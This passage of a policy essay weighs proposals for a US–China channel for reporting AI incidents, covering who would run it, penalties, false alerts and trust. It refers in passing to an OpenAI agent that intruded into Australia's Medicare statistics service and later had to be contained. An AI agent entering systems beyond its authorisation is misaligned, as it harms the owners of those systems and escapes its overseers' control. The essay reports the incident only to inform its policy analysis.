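- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- reviewing incidents together afterwards

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone. Most of this would make each side better able to answer questions about an incident, because the people who had to explain it would already have met and would use the same terms.

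The joint reviews could also make alerts more credible. If an alert proved accurate, the receiver would have more reason to believe the next one, much as Sartori's model of reputation predicts. Godek and Elmgren take the US–China maritime safety meetings as their model and argue that such forums last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China has cancelled those meetings in protest.

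Elmgren and Koh focus on the notification channel itself, which they want to be bilateral, voluntary and limited to technical facts. Regular exchanges would keep it working between emergencies. Neither side would use it to accuse the other or to trade intelligence.

They also suggest who might run the channel. In Washington, the State Department could lead, since it already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with leading AI companies, would supply the expertise. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, or that agency could lead.

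This arrangement most directly addresses the capacity to answer. Elmgren and Koh hope that the Cyberspace Administration could pass an alert to technical staff before it goes up the political chain. It probably could, but staff who understood the message would still need permission to answer it, and permission has been harder to get on the defence line. Xiao proposes starting more modestly, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which the two governments could later develop into a fuller arrangement. A list of names and numbers would at least help an American official avoid what happened to OpenAI's email to Australia, which sat in a public inbox.

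Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (Institute for Security and Technology) for a "habit of talking" that starts before anything goes wrong. Such a habit mainly helps by making governments more willing to use the channel. It also makes a refusal to talk more noticeable, although a government could still suspend the contacts in protest.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a Chinese commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster, calls for firmer rules in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wants shared grades of risk, agreement on what to report, how quickly and with what information, and consequences for a side that fails to report. It cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would have to wait for November.

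The American researchers want a voluntary channel while a commentator close to the Chinese state wants a binding one, contrary to what the usual complaint about China and hotlines would suggest. A penalty could encourage reporting. In the earlier example of a hidden accident, a government lost 10 units by admitting it and 20 by getting caught. If breaking a formal promise added another 20 to the loss from getting caught, the chance of discovery at which reporting becomes the better choice would fall from 50% to 25%.

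Only the other government could enforce the penalty, most obviously by withholding its own alerts, and then both sides would know less. Binding rules would also take longer to negotiate and would give each government more reason to define incidents narrowly. A voluntary channel with clear criteria seems the better start, but the Chinese demand is worth testing because a government can't easily object to meeting deadlines it has proposed.

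| Proposal | Main idea | Conditions it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | A new line, or an agreement to use existing ones | Availability and some willingness |
| Godek and Elmgren | Standing forum with technical subgroups | Capacity to answer; credibility through joint reviews |
| Elmgren and Koh | Narrow, voluntary civilian channel in routine use | Willingness and capacity to answer; some availability |
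| Xiao | Named emergency contacts | Availability and capacity to answer |
| Kelly and colleagues | Regular contact before a crisis | Willingness |
| LaRoche | Shared criteria for alerts and responses | Capacity to answer; fewer excuses for silence |
| Yuyuan Tantian | Deadlines and consequences | Willingness |

Credibility gets the least attention. Elmgren and Koh deliberately keep questions of blame off the channel, which makes it easier to use. But after an intrusion, the receiver will mainly want to know whether somebody ordered it, and the channel only lets the sender describe what the system did.

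### Would either side trust an alert?

Distrust grew while the two governments negotiated. Xiao advised them not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved again to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne).

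An incident channel can still work between governments that distrust each other. Governments that trusted each other would hardly need one, and the Soviet Union and the United States built theirs within a year of nearly going to war. Xiao also mentions that a Chinese open-source model helped to contain OpenAI's agent at Hugging Face, so technical help can cross the border even without an agreement. But distrust limits the messages that will work, mostly to facts that the receiver can check.

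A government could also send a false alert to make its rival shut down a valuable system, or to see what the rival's experts reveal in their reply. Suppose an alert asks an American company to take a model offline for a day, which would do 5 units of harm, and ignoring a genuine warning would do 100. Then the company should comply if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the warning is genuine. A dishonest sender could exploit that caution, but not for long, since each exposed lie would make the next alert less believable.

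The better protection is to send alerts that give information without making demands. A message that gives the time, the network addresses and whether the system is still running lets the receiver decide what to do. A dishonest sender also has less to gain from such a message than from one demanding a shutdown or a copy of the company's records.

Both sides worry about revealing secrets. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials respond to this worry in Washington by saying that safety talks give the United States valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That may persuade Americans, but it gives anyone in Beijing who reads it a good reason to say less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, more usefully suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.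 Moscow's notice about the submarine K-219 was similarly limited.

### Would it survive the next quarrel?

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to host the channel because Beijing has so often suspended military contacts. They also want both governments to recognise it formally and provide for its renewal. This seems sensible, but the AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. If the channel stays attached to the tariff negotiations, a dispute over rare earths or soybeans could interrupt it as easily as a visit to Taiwan interrupted the military talks. A separate office with its own staff would be somewhat safer.

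The channel could also fall out of use without any quarrel. The Geneva talks stopped after one round, with no dramatic cancellation to explain the gap of more than two years that followed. Regular test messages would help because officials would notice within days if one side stopped replying.

China might ask for something in return for taking part, as it has done with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best safeguard is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, because then neither can demand concessions for taking part. This is plausible, but the channel would then depend on a balance that neither government controls. If one country pulled far ahead in AI, or just felt safer, the bargaining would start again.

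Trump said at the September summit that he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He can still support an alert channel, since it doesn't restrict what companies may build. But a government can only report what it knows, and Elmgren and Koh say that both countries' domestic systems for reporting incidents are still underdeveloped. If Washington won't require companies to report incidents quickly, it will often have nothing to send. Elmgren and Koh would start building the channel anyway, since waiting for mature domestic systems could take too long.

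Abiri also objects that notification only helps after something has gone wrong, and therefore wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent had put model testing on the expected American agenda, so the gap may be smaller than it seems, although comparing testing methods falls far short of requiring companies to use them.

Some people in China worry about who decides what the talks cover. Xiao regrets that Beijing had not published its own agenda, which left Washington to shape much of the agenda for the talks. Yuyuan Tantian wants China to take a full part and other countries to have a say. Xinhua reported that the Chinese foreign ministry stressed the central role of the United Nations when it welcomed further talks in September. Many Chinese officials must have seen the American decision to leave out chip controls as Washington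 choosing the topics that suited it.

A narrow agenda is still defensible. If the channel had to wait for an agreement on chips, it might never open, and both countries would benefit from hearing about a runaway system regardless of export controls. The American side could partly address the complaint by accepting the Chinese proposal to define grades of risk first. Washington would give up little by doing so, and it needs the definitions anyway.

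### Sending one incident through the channel

Suppose the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026 had instead entered a similar Chinese service, and the channel had already been open on the terms made public so far.

| Step | What the public terms provide | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the intrusion | Nothing | This took up to 54 days in the real case |
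| OpenAI tells the US government | Nothing | The company may keep investigating first |
| Officials decide whether to send an alert | The incident must be "serious" | OpenAI found no sign of access to personal records |
| Washington sends the alert | A direct channel | Neither government has named an office to send it |
| Someone in Beijing receives it | A direct channel | Neither government has named an office to receive it |
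| Beijing responds | Nothing | It could ask for records, protest or stay silent |

The longest delay in reporting the intrusion would come at the first step, before any government was involved. But even if OpenAI had found it within an hour and phoned Washington at once, the alert could easily have stopped at the third step, because American officials could have concluded in good faith that viewing some unpublished health statistics was not a national security event. Beijing might then have read about the intrusion on OpenAI's website and wondered why Washington had not used the new channel.

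The result would be worse if China found the agent first. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. Taken literally, that would let the United States report the agent but give China no way to ask whether it is American. Chinese officials could ask through the embassy, or through the AI channel anyway, but the United States has not publicly promised to answer. In the power company scenario, asking early brought the explanation forward by eight hours.

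In the reverse case, somebody might use a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, to attack American hospitals. The attacker could be running it on a rented computer in Brazil. The model's developer would have no records of the attack, and the Chinese government might hear about it from the news. Elmgren and Koh would include such cases as a shared risk. Bessent's wording would seem to make Beijing responsible for reporting an attack that it had no way of seeing.
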